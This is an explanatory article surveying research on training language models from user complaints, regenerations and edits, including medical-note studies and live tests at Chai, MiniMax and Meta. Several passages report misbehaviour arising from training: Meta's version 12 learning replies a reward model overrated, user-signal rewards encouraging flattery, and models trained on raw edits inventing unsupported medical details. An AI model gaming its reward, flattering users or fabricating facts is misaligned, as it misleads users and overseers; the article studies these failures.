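For the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 answers. A model judged whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. It was shown the complaint, which favors an answer written in response to it, even if the attempted fix is wrong. The rise from 70% to 89% is therefore much less certain than the results for planted errors. So are the 34% and 54% figures, because the same verdicts determined which answers the judge should have preferred.

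The judge comparing the two versions, by contrast, wasn't given the complaint. It may have missed some corrections because it lacked information about what the user wanted, as happened to GPT-4 in the WildFeedback study when it had no checklist. That can't fully explain the earlier results, though, because Liu, Zhang and Choi's revised answers didn't win even when the reward model was given the complaint.

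Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer on the spot. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the drop on WildBench came after training. Both findings could be right, since a complaint can help a model fix its current answer even if training on the fixed answers teaches it to add things the next user doesn't want.

### One user's wish or everyone's?

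The two studies also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, which other people asking for pasta may not want. A model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback applied generally, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 decisions they checked. Liu, Zhang and Choi applied no such filter, so much of their training data may have reflected personal wishes.

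*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to separate repairs from changes of goal. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request x, and let V(x;c) be the subset that also have a property c the user asks for later.

- If V(x;c) = V(x), every good answer already needed the property. Correcting a factual error is an example, and the researchers call this a Fix.
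- If V(x;c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, the property is an optional refinement, such as explaining something with a kitchen analogy.
- Anything else gives no reliable guide to improving the answer. It may be a new request, contradict the old one or be too vague to use.

A message can contain all three, so the researchers split messages into parts before classifying them. In real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable. Fewer than a third of the usable parts identified something the original answer should have contained. That share is lower than the 47.9% Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, perhaps because a detail can help most people without being essential. Both figures depend on a model's judgement.

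Li and colleagues train the main model only on the fixes. A separate add-on learns when a refinement would suit the request and then prompts the main model to revise its answer. With another base model, Ministral 3 14B, this system scored 66.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Training the main model on the refinements as well reduced the score to 64.6%, and discarding them reduced it to 64.3%. The differences are small but well outside the variation between training runs. Refinements therefore seem worth keeping, provided the model doesn't apply them to everyone.

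### Learning from the message without a second answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid preference pairs altogether. Their method looks at the original answer y and asks how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had already read the user's next message, o. Each token gets the score

Aᵢ = log[ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

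where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i. If reading the message lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its score is log 0.5, or −0.69, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer and gets a whole sentence. After the user objects, the unnecessary words get negative scores.

When a user changes the subject, the new message barely shifts the probabilities, so it has little effect on training. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback data. With the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it reached 50.7%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding problems fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

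The method doesn't separate personal wishes from general ones. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the model learns to write work emails more formally for everyone. That is an advantage when the model serves only one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports improvements for individual users.

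But simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues compared two sets of training data and found fully usable feedback for 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly narrowed the gap.

### How much do the words add?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the simulated user explained about the planted errors. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of errors fixed, compared with no feedback.

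| What the user explains | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9.3 | 31.6 |
| What the problem is | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 3.4 | 10.3 |

Pressing regenerate conveys at most what the last row does, and not even that if the user was just curious. A prompt edit can reveal more, because comparing the two prompts shows what the user added or changed. If someone replaces "Write a summary" with "Write a summary in 100 words", the developer learns that length mattered, but not whether the user wanted a short summary from the start or decided on it after seeing a long one.

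## What does editing an answer reveal, and how is a model trained on it?

When people edit an answer, they show the developer where it went wrong and what they wanted instead. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) studied a tool that drafts medical notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work. In one case, a patient reported having no more chest pain, but the draft read only "chest pain". The edited note read "Denies chest pain." In another, the draft read "Fish oil." and the user added "2 capsules twice a day".

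An edit shows which words were wrong and what should replace them, whereas pressing the regenerate button shows neither. An edit also shows which words the user kept, but this is weaker evidence because people can keep a mistake they didn't notice.

An edited text isn't always a good training example. People often stop editing once the text is good enough for their purpose. They also add facts that the model had no access to, such as the Friday deadline in the email to the landlord. And they leave many bad answers unedited, because starting again is easier.

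### Which answers do people edit?

Editing makes sense when it takes less work than writing the text from scratch or asking for another answer, so most edits probably come from drafts that were nearly right. The best evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians have to check AI drafts before sending or filing them.

Many drafts never reach the editing stage. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the average clinician used only 20% of the replies AI drafted for them. The rate ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care pharmacists. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports higher use in a Dutch-speaking setting, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

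A developer could pair an unused draft with the reply the clinician wrote instead. But the draft isn't necessarily bad, since the clinician may not have read it.

Drafts of medical notes get lighter edits. In the 960 notes covered by *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Specialty may explain part of this range, as the median was 8% in family practice and 34% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). Changing 20% of a note's words could therefore indicate a poor draft or an unusually good one, depending on the physician.

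People also catch some faults more easily than others. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions can be hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A model that learns from edits will probably get too few corrections for what it leaves out.

### Treating an edit as an improvement

Even if people stop editing once the text is good enough, the result should usually be better than the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims built a theory called coactive learning on this idea in 2012. In each round, the system gives an answer y, the user returns an improved version ȳ, which need not be the best possible answer y*, and the system learns from the pair.

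The theory measures how helpful an edit is by how much of the gap between the draft and the best answer it closes. An edit is α-informative if

R(x,ȳ) − R(x,y) ≥ α [R(x,y*) − R(x,y)] − ξ

where R is the user's hidden score for an answer to prompt x. Suppose the draft deserves 4 points, the edited version 6 and the best possible answer 9. The edit gains 2 of the 5 available points, so α is 0.4. The slack term ξ allows for edits that gain less than this or make the text worse.

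Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the theory beyond the simple linear models of the original work. They consider a system's regret, which is how far its answers fall short of the best ones on average, and prove that

regret ≤ (average ranking loss + average ξ) / α

The proof assumes the system always gives the answer it scores highest. If the user can improve that answer, the system must have ranked the two versions wrongly, and the ranking loss for that round is the size of the improvement. As the system gets better at ranking such pairs, it makes fewer and smaller mistakes, so its regret falls.

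When edits improve the text only slightly, α is small and the guarantee is weaker, but regret can still fall towards zero. Harmful edits are a bigger problem because their contribution to ξ doesn't shrink as the system learns. If users keep making the text worse, the theory doesn't guarantee good answers, however much data there is.

Tucker and colleagues call their method for language models CoRLL. The model samples one or more answers and shows the one with the highest probability relative to its probability under a frozen reference copy of the model. The user edits that answer, and the two versions become a preference pair. After collecting a batch of pairs, typically 64, the developer takes one DPO step and continues with the updated model. Ordinary preference training compares two answers from the model, so when both are poor, the preferred one is poor too. With an edit, the user can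 supply something the model would rarely have written.

### How well did CoRLL work?

Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model and on general assistance with a 13-billion-parameter model. Collecting edits from people would have cost too much, so they trained an expert model for each task and used it to simulate a user. In the main version, the expert wrote five answers, and the simulated user returned the one that improved least on the draft. In another version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft, and rewriting five was enough for the model being trained to improve.

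GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the models before training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained one.

| Training data | Summaries | General assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated edits, always an improvement | 67% | 59% |
| Simulated edits, some of them worse than the draft | 67% | 59% |
| Comparisons between two of the model's own answers | 56% | 54% |

The simulated edits worked better than ordinary comparisons, even though the expert judged the comparisons without error. But only the edits gave the model text from a better writer.

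The second row seems reassuring only about mild label noise. As the models improved, the expert found it harder to beat their drafts, and by the end more than 35% of the summary pairs and 45% of the assistance pairs had the wrong winner. These errors were mild because the simulated user was set up to return the best of the five answers when none beat the draft, and that answer was often nearly as good. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about edits that are much worse than the draft, or about errors that many users make in the same direction.

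### Three ways to train on one edit

CoRLL uses an edit only as a preference pair. Misra and colleagues also use the other two signals from the landlord example, the text to imitate and the amount of editing. Imitation is ordinary supervised training, which maximises the average of log π(y′|x) over the edited texts y′. To learn from the amount of editing, the developer trains a second model to predict it, then uses reinforcement learning to find answers with little predicted editing.

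Misra and colleagues measure how much a user changed a draft by the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In their experiments, they counted edits to words and punctuation marks and divided the total by the length of the draft. The result can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot to a short draft.

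Edit distance measures how much a user changed, not how bad the error was. In the examples from Yao and colleagues, the user added one word to record that the patient had no chest pain and five words to record the dose of fish oil. By edit distance, the second draft was five times as bad. Physicians also edit differently, so the same draft can score differently depending on who receives it.

The three methods also differ in how they treat answers the user accepts without changes. In DPO, the draft and the "edited" text are then identical, so the two terms in the loss cancel and the model learns nothing. Imitation reinforces the answer, and the cost method assigns it a cost of zero.

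### Does an edit fit the Bradley–Terry model?

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which describes someone choosing between two available answers. A user who edits is given only one answer and writes the other. Misra and colleagues therefore ask how users would have to edit for DPO to be justified.

Let q(y′|x,y) be the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′. Let c(x,y) be the average amount of editing that users do to y. With this cost as a negative reward, the formula behind DPO gives the ideal model in terms of the original one, π_ref:

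π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Misra and colleagues then make what they call the balance assumption:

q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

If the ideal model would write version B three times as often as version A, the assumption implies that users who receive A turn it into B three times as often as users who receive B turn it into A.

The Bradley–Terry form follows in a few steps. A log can contain an edit between y and y′ for two reasons. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The odds that y′ is the edited version are therefore

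[π_ref(y|x) · q(y′|x,y)] / [π_ref(y′|x) · q(y|x,y′)]

The balance assumption lets us replace the ratio of the q terms with π*(y′|x)/π*(y|x). After substituting the formula for π*, both π_ref and Z(x) cancel, leaving odds of exp([c(x,y) − c(x,y′)]/β). Hence

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ([c(x,y) − c(x,y′)] / β)

The equation printed in the paper omits the division by β that the formula for the ideal model requires. If β is 0.1 and the cost of y is 0.2 higher than that of y′, the correct probability is 0.88, but the printed equation gives 0.55.

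The missing factor also affects what DPO learns. The DPO loss multiplies its log-ratios by β, so if users behaved exactly as assumed, training would converge to a log-ratio difference of [c(x,y) − c(x,y′)]/β², whereas the ideal model's difference is [c(x,y) − c(x,y′)]/β. With β = 0.1, DPO would train the model toward a preference ten times too strong on the log scale. Setting the constant in the DPO loss to 1 would remove the mismatch. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues chose the constant by testing several values on held-out edits, so the error may not have affected their results.

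People may not edit in this balanced way, because many corrections go in only one direction. If a patient has no chest pain, doctors may change "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain", but they won't make the reverse change for the same patient. The balance assumption would then hold exactly only if the ideal model never wrote "chest pain" for that patient. But the formula for π* gives some probability to every answer the original model can write, so the assumption can hold only approximately when edits go one way.

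Misra and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who satisfies the condition exactly. This user ignores the draft, writing the best answer with a certain probability and otherwise picking any answer at random. Real editors, however, start from the draft and keep much of it. The paper leaves a study with real people to future work.

### What each method needs

Misra and colleagues also derive a bound for each method, showing what determines how close it gets to the ideal model.

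How well imitation works depends on how good the edited texts are. Suppose the user has at least a probability γ of turning any given draft into the best answer. One round of editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the original model and the ideal one. The paper measures this gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers. If the gap starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.1 when γ is 0.8, but may remain as high as 0.45 when γ is 0.1. More data helps the model imitate the edited texts more closely, but it can't close the gap that remains after editing.

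The DPO bound doesn't depend on γ, because a partial improvement still puts the pair in the right order, and the error can shrink towards zero with enough data. DPO instead needs the balance assumption and logged pairs that cover the kinds of answers the trained model might write. The amount of data required also rises steeply if training may move the model far from the original.

Learning from the cost doesn't need the balance assumption. It works well when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already writes good answers fairly often. If good answers are rare in the log, the developer has little evidence of their cost. Misra and colleagues analysed a cautious version of this method, which assumes the highest cost consistent with the data, but found it too hard to implement for their experiments.

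### Results with thorough and partial editors

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. Each type of document had a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured" and "respectful" for emails to superiors. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied only some of it each time. The researchers trained separate models on each editor's edits.

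They also trained a model on the DPO and imitation losses combined. A fifth approach chose one of the three trained models for each request, favouring the one with the lowest average cost so far but giving some preference to those it had tried less often.

The test used 200 new requests for each task and always had a thorough editor. The table shows the average edit cost, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
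|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from partial editors, as the theory predicts. The combined loss was by far the best for summaries. It wasn't the best for emails, where it roughly tied with DPO for thorough editors and barely improved on the untrained model for partial ones. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have given the imitation part the wrong weight, because they chose the weight by how well the model predicted held-out edits rather than by the edit cost.

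On summaries, training with DPO on thorough edits left users with more work than no training at all. One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the edited text and the draft. The edited text can become less likely during training as long as the draft becomes less likely still, and the lost probability then goes to texts that nobody wrote or approved. The imitation loss counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the edited text. Models trained with either DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring how much editing users had to do.

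The ranking of methods also changed with the simulated user. When Llama 3.3 70B edited the emails at test time, the combined loss beat DPO for the model trained on thorough edits (0.24 against DPO's 0.30, where lower is better), but still lost for the model trained on partial edits (0.40 against 0.30). Choosing among the trained models never won outright, but it avoided the worst failures with both simulated users.

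### Learning from the changed words

DPO has another problem when people change only a few words. The email to the landlord and its edited version share their first 12 words. The model gives those words the same probability in both texts, so they cancel in the DPO loss. Training can therefore make the good opening less likely without increasing the loss.

Yao and colleagues designed a loss, called SALT, for training a model on edited text. An algorithm lines up the draft with the edited text and marks which words the user kept, deleted or inserted. Training then raises the probability of the kept and inserted words. For the deleted words, it uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the word. This loss is large when the model gives a high probability to a word that the user deleted.

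Their data came from real use by ten physicians. In the edited notes, only 6% of tokens had changed. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,279 short passages and measured how much its notes overlapped in wording with the edited ones. SALT scored 0.394, imitation scored 0.381, and the better of two DPO settings scored 0.379. Yao and colleagues say DPO did poorly because it treats the whole draft as bad, even though the user kept most of it. The differences are small, and a modern model might behave differently.

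Training on edits also made a model worse at its original task. In a test with another small model, overlap with the reference notes in the older dataset fell from 36.1 to 34.3 after imitation and to 34.8 after SALT. Mixing older examples into the training and applying SALT to them too raised the overlap to 36.3. A developer who trains on a product's edits should therefore also test the model on other tasks.

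### Describing the user's taste in words

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) propose a framework called PRELUDE, in which the system infers a written description of what the user likes and adds it to future prompts. Their method for doing this is called CIPHER.

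1. When a request arrives, the system finds the most similar past requests, usually the closest five.
2. A language model combines the descriptions saved with those requests into one.
3. The system adds that description to the prompt and writes a draft.
4. If the user changes little, the system saves the description with the new request. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and saves the answer.

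Saving descriptions by type of request matters because people want different things in different situations. One simulated user wanted chatty emails to friends and formal reports to superiors. The system wasn't given the document type, so it had to infer it from the text.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user for 200 rounds of each task. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced total editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods inferred one description of preferences for all requests, so they applied preferences in the wrong place and increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35% over the same baseline.

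CIPHER's output needed about five times as much editing as that of a system given the hidden preferences. For research abstracts, the simulated user wanted simple English in the style of a tweet, with foreshadowing and emojis. After 193 rounds, CIPHER's description was "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", which correctly includes emojis but adds bullet points that weren't among the user's preferences.

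Users can read and correct a description of their preferences, which they can't do with a model's weights. Gao and colleagues also point out that retraining a model for each user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety tests done on the original model. But one edit can support several descriptions. If a user adds "before Friday" to an email about a boiler repair, the system might infer that the user likes firm deadlines and put one in every email, when the user only wanted the boiler fixed by the weekend.

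### What simulated editors leave untested

The experiments with CoRLL, CIPHER and the three training signals all used language models to simulate users. These simulated users had fixed preferences and didn't tire of editing. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already met every preference, so they had to add a separate step asking whether the draft needed editing.

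The simulated edits were also much larger than those in the medical studies. The untrained model's summaries had an edit cost of 0.95, so the simulated user made almost as many changes as there were words in the draft. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their notes. Turning a news summary into a children's story takes more rewriting than checking a medical note, but a method that works on heavy rewrites may not work when the user changes only a few words.

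In a small test by Gao and colleagues, three people edited a mixture of drafts from CIPHER and from the system that knew the hidden preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of the other system's. But the researchers told the participants which preferences to apply, so the test shows that people can follow the same instructions as GPT-4, but not whether people editing their own work have tastes that a short description can capture.

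Real edits are often about facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. A passage could contain several kinds of change.

| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
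| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and expressions of certainty | 7.2% |

These figures probably understate changes of style, because the researchers had no category for layout or length, though they saw clinicians often reorganise or shorten the text. Facts still clearly mattered a great deal. Replies to patients show a similar pattern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance.

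The simulated users in the experiments on CIPHER and the three training signals mainly edited for style. They saw the same document as the model, plus a list of preferences, so they had no new facts to add. A real doctor editing an answer may know facts the model doesn't, from examining the patient, speaking to a colleague or seeing a test result.

### Edits that add what the model couldn't know

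Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts medical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. Those changes could well be correct, but a model that learns to write such details without having the information will have to make them up.

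The researchers couldn't publish the real edits, so they built a partly artificial dataset to test the effect of training on edits. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from the patients' earlier records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written at the time, so the facts it added came from clinicians.

Imitating the edited summaries made all three models cover more of what clinicians had written, but it also made them less faithful to the records. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a score for matching medical concepts rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while an accuracy rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. A developer who measured only similarity to the edited notes would have considered the training a success. Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation, but a preference pair from the same edit would also mark the edited version as better, even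 when the records don't support it.

Before training, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to split each edit into separate changes, check them against the patient's records and reverse those it couldn't support. Models trained on the filtered edits still covered more of what clinicians wanted, with little or no loss of accuracy. The more unsupported changes the researchers removed, the more faithful the models became.

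Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In 80% of cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. They judged summaries from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's in 90% of cases. Ten stays is a small sample, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

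The filter makes mistakes too. On one model's drafts, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported a change. It did much worse at separating personal preferences from changes that most clinicians would want, agreeing with experts in only 13 of 25 cases. Yao and colleagues had warned that developers would need to separate corrections from personal taste. Removing the changes that the filter classified as personal reduced some of the gains, so some of those changes were probably useful to everyone.

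In the email to the landlord, the filter would change "before Friday" back to "at your earliest convenience", leaving no edit to learn from. That would stop the model from learning to invent deadlines, but also discard the evidence that this user cared about timing. A better assistant might have asked when the boiler needed fixing. None of these methods can teach a model to ask that from the edited email alone, because the email shows only the user's answer.

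## What happened when deployed products trained on these signals?

Most of the experiments on edited answers used simulated users. A company with a live product can run a more direct test by training a model on what its users did, giving it to a random group of users, and comparing their behaviour with that of a group still using the old model. Several makers of character chat apps and code editors have published the results of such tests.

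### Retry labels at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company wrote in a blog post about its training methods that the app served more than 70 million replies a day. Users regenerated about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. The company therefore collected about 14 million regenerations a day, 20 times as many as ratings.

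*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes how Chai used this data in 2023. Its chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels. Current chatbots are far stronger. The researchers tried two main labelling rules. The retry rule labelled a reply bad if the user regenerated it for any reason, and acceptable otherwise. The continuation rule labelled a reply bad if the user stopped chatting soon after it.

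The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. The app then generated four replies to each message and showed the user the one the model scored highest (best-of-N selection). The chatbot itself stayed the same, so any change in users' behaviour came from this selection. Each live test compared a random group of users who got the selected replies with a group who got ordinary ones, usually over 12 hours.

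| What the reward model predicted | Training examples | Increase in average conversation length |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conversation continued | 12 million | 50.9% ± 1.7 |
| Whether the user retried | 12 million | 20.6% ± 1.5 |
| Whether the user retried | 6 million | 16.0% ± 1.5 |
| Whether the user retried | 3 million | 9.0% ± 1.4 |
| Whether the user retried | 1.5 million | 8.6% ± 1.4 |

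Retry labels contained useful information. If the reward model had learned nothing from them, the app would in effect have picked one of the four replies at random, and conversations wouldn't have become longer.

Continuation labels did much better, but the comparison favours them. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether people would keep talking, then judged both models by how long people talked. They acknowledge that the result isn't surprising.

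Average conversation length is also an imperfect measure. A few conversations ran to thousands of messages and would have skewed the average, so the researchers counted only those with at most 100. If a better model lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation was excluded.

About 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no detectable difference to conversation length (1.2% ± 2.5), but models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively. This suggests that the selection helped more by avoiding bad replies than by finding excellent ones, and a retry is mainly a sign of a bad reply.

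### The 30-day test

The researchers also followed separate groups of new users for 30 days. They measured retention, the share of users who were chatting on the 30th day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to a group served without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
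| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Retry labels barely lengthened conversations, but they raised retention about twice as much as continuation labels did. If the margins are standard errors, the retry model's lead over the continuation model is about two standard errors, so it's probably real. The further gain from combining the labels is small enough to be noise.

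Conversation length was therefore a poor guide to which model kept people coming back. Chai usually ran the slow retention test only on models that had set a new record for conversation length, a rule that would have excluded the retry model.

Combining the labels makes sense because each rule misses bad replies that the other can catch. If a user closes the app because of a bad reply, the retry rule marks the reply as acceptable because the user didn't regenerate it. If the user instead regenerates the bad reply and then chats for another hour, the continuation rule can mark it as good.

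The model trained to avoid retries reduced them by 7.9%, slightly less than the 8.7% achieved by the model trained only to keep conversations going. The most likely explanation is chance, since the paper gives no margins of error for these figures and the gap is under one percentage point. The two groups also contained different people by the end. If the users who retry most are also the most likely to leave, retaining more of them would raise a model's retry rate.

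All three models prevented only a minority of retries. If users initially regenerated 20% of replies, as on the wider app, a relative fall of 8% would leave 18.4%. Some of the remaining retries probably came from people who wanted several versions or were just curious, so choosing a better reply wouldn't stop them. In other cases, all four of the chatbot's replies may have been poor, leaving no good one to choose.

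The paper went online unfinished. It contains a note to add a hypothesis, an X in place of several numbers, and the same table twice. The formula for the continuation rule puts one reply in both the good and the bad group. These flaws don't make the measured results wrong, but they make the experiment hard to repeat exactly. The results also cover only engagement. People talked longer and came back more often, but that doesn't show that the replies were more accurate or better for users.

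### Why such a crude label could work

Chai's rule must have mislabelled many replies, and the selection still helped. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose users regenerate a fraction c of replies for reasons unrelated to the reply, and regenerate the rest only if they dislike them. If a reply has a probability d of being disliked, the chance of a retry is

P(retry) = c + (1 − c) × d

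With c = 0.1, a reply that 10% of users dislike gets a retry 19% of the time, and a reply that 30% dislike gets one 37% of the time. The worse reply has the higher retry rate for any c below 1. Curiosity shrinks the gap between the two rates, so the reward model needs more data to detect it, but Chai had plenty of data and needed only to know which reply was worse.

Comparing replies to the same message also removes some of the bias. If people retry more often during romantic scenes, the reward model predicts more retries for all four candidates, and their ranking stays the same.

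This reasoning fails when people like a reply but its content leads them to retry it. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* suggests that this happens. MiniMax, which runs the character chat apps Talkie and Xingye, found that people press regenerate mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get what the company calls their own "perfect moment". A reply that opens such a scene may get many retries because the user cares so much about the scene. A reward model trained on Chai's rule could then learn to favor duller replies that never start one.

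MiniMax decided not to train on its users' raw signals, and reports that models trained on raw feedback overfitted to clickbait-like patterns or became bland. Instead, it pays a large team of annotators to use the apps as ordinary users would, then filters their retries, likes and other behaviour before training. It also found that time spent in a session predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier signal, which is another reason to be wary of Chai's conversation-length results. MiniMax publishes no figures for these findings, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

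MiniMax also found a problem with live tests. Long-term users had grown attached to the way their characters spoke, and some switched back to the old model from a new one that MiniMax considered better. A live test on existing users can therefore make a better model look worse because it's unfamiliar. Chai's 30-day test avoided this by using only new users.

### What Meta kept and what it dropped

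Meta had more users than Chai but relied less on their behaviour. Nie and colleagues name regenerating as one of the user actions that indicate users' experience, but don't include it in their table of tested signals. The signals in the table are whether the user continues within ten minutes, reacts with a love emoji, gives a thumbs up, gives a thumbs down, or writes feedback. The paper doesn't explain why regeneration is missing.

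The researchers ended up using two of the five signals, continuing and thumbs up, and only to help choose training examples. For each prompt from real conversations, a model wrote several replies and reward models ranked them. If the best reply scored high enough, the chat model learned to imitate it.

Meta also used reinforcement learning, in which the chat model repeatedly writes replies, gets scores for them and adjusts itself to score higher. Nie and colleagues decided against using the user-signal models as direct rewards in this process. Repeated adjustment gives the chat model many chances to find replies that a reward model overrates. Choosing among a few existing replies can also pick an overrated one, but it doesn't keep searching for replies that are even more overrated.

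They give four reasons for not trusting the user-signal models with that job:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often give no thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. A model trained on these labels favours long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The model gives those phrases credit for the approval, which encourages flattery.
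- **Uneven label ratios.** The ratio of positive to negative labels varies with what people are doing, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict the labels quite well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply at all.
- **Confounding context.** A user who was already happy is more likely to approve of the next reply. The model learns to look for signs of happiness earlier in the conversation instead of assessing the latest reply.

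The uneven ratios and the earlier mood do more harm when a reply must reach a fixed score to enter the training data, because replies in cheerful conversations will pass more often. Comparing replies to the same prompt reduces the harm, since the activity and mood are the same for every candidate. Delayed feedback and ending bias distort even that comparison, because the reward model scores a long answer above a question and a warm goodbye above a plain one.

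Regenerations would have some of these problems too. MiniMax's turning points are an example of uneven ratios, with many retries in some scenes and few in others. But a retry immediately follows a particular reply, so delay should be less of a problem than with a thumbs up that arrives three turns later.

### What went wrong in version 12

Meta's live tests ran for a week and measured breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters that week, and depth is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. The table shows how each new version changed these measures and how often a reward model preferred its replies to the old version's, on conversations from the public and on conversations from inside the company.

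| Version | Reward model preferred it, public | Reward model preferred it, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest score on public conversations and was the only one of the five to reduce depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained it too hard against the reward model. It had learned to write replies that the reward model scored too highly, in situations where the reward model had too little data to score them accurately. On internal conversations, the reward model scored the old version higher.

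As a safeguard, the researchers now aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on public conversations and did very well with users. Version 11 had also done very well with a score of 66.5%, before the limit existed. The gap between the two scores looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others. But any threshold would be a guess, because only one version has failed.

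The paper also blames heavy use of emojis in version 12, but its figures don't support this. Emojis appeared in 16.7% of that version's replies, down from 20.2% two versions earlier and 27.8% in the first version.

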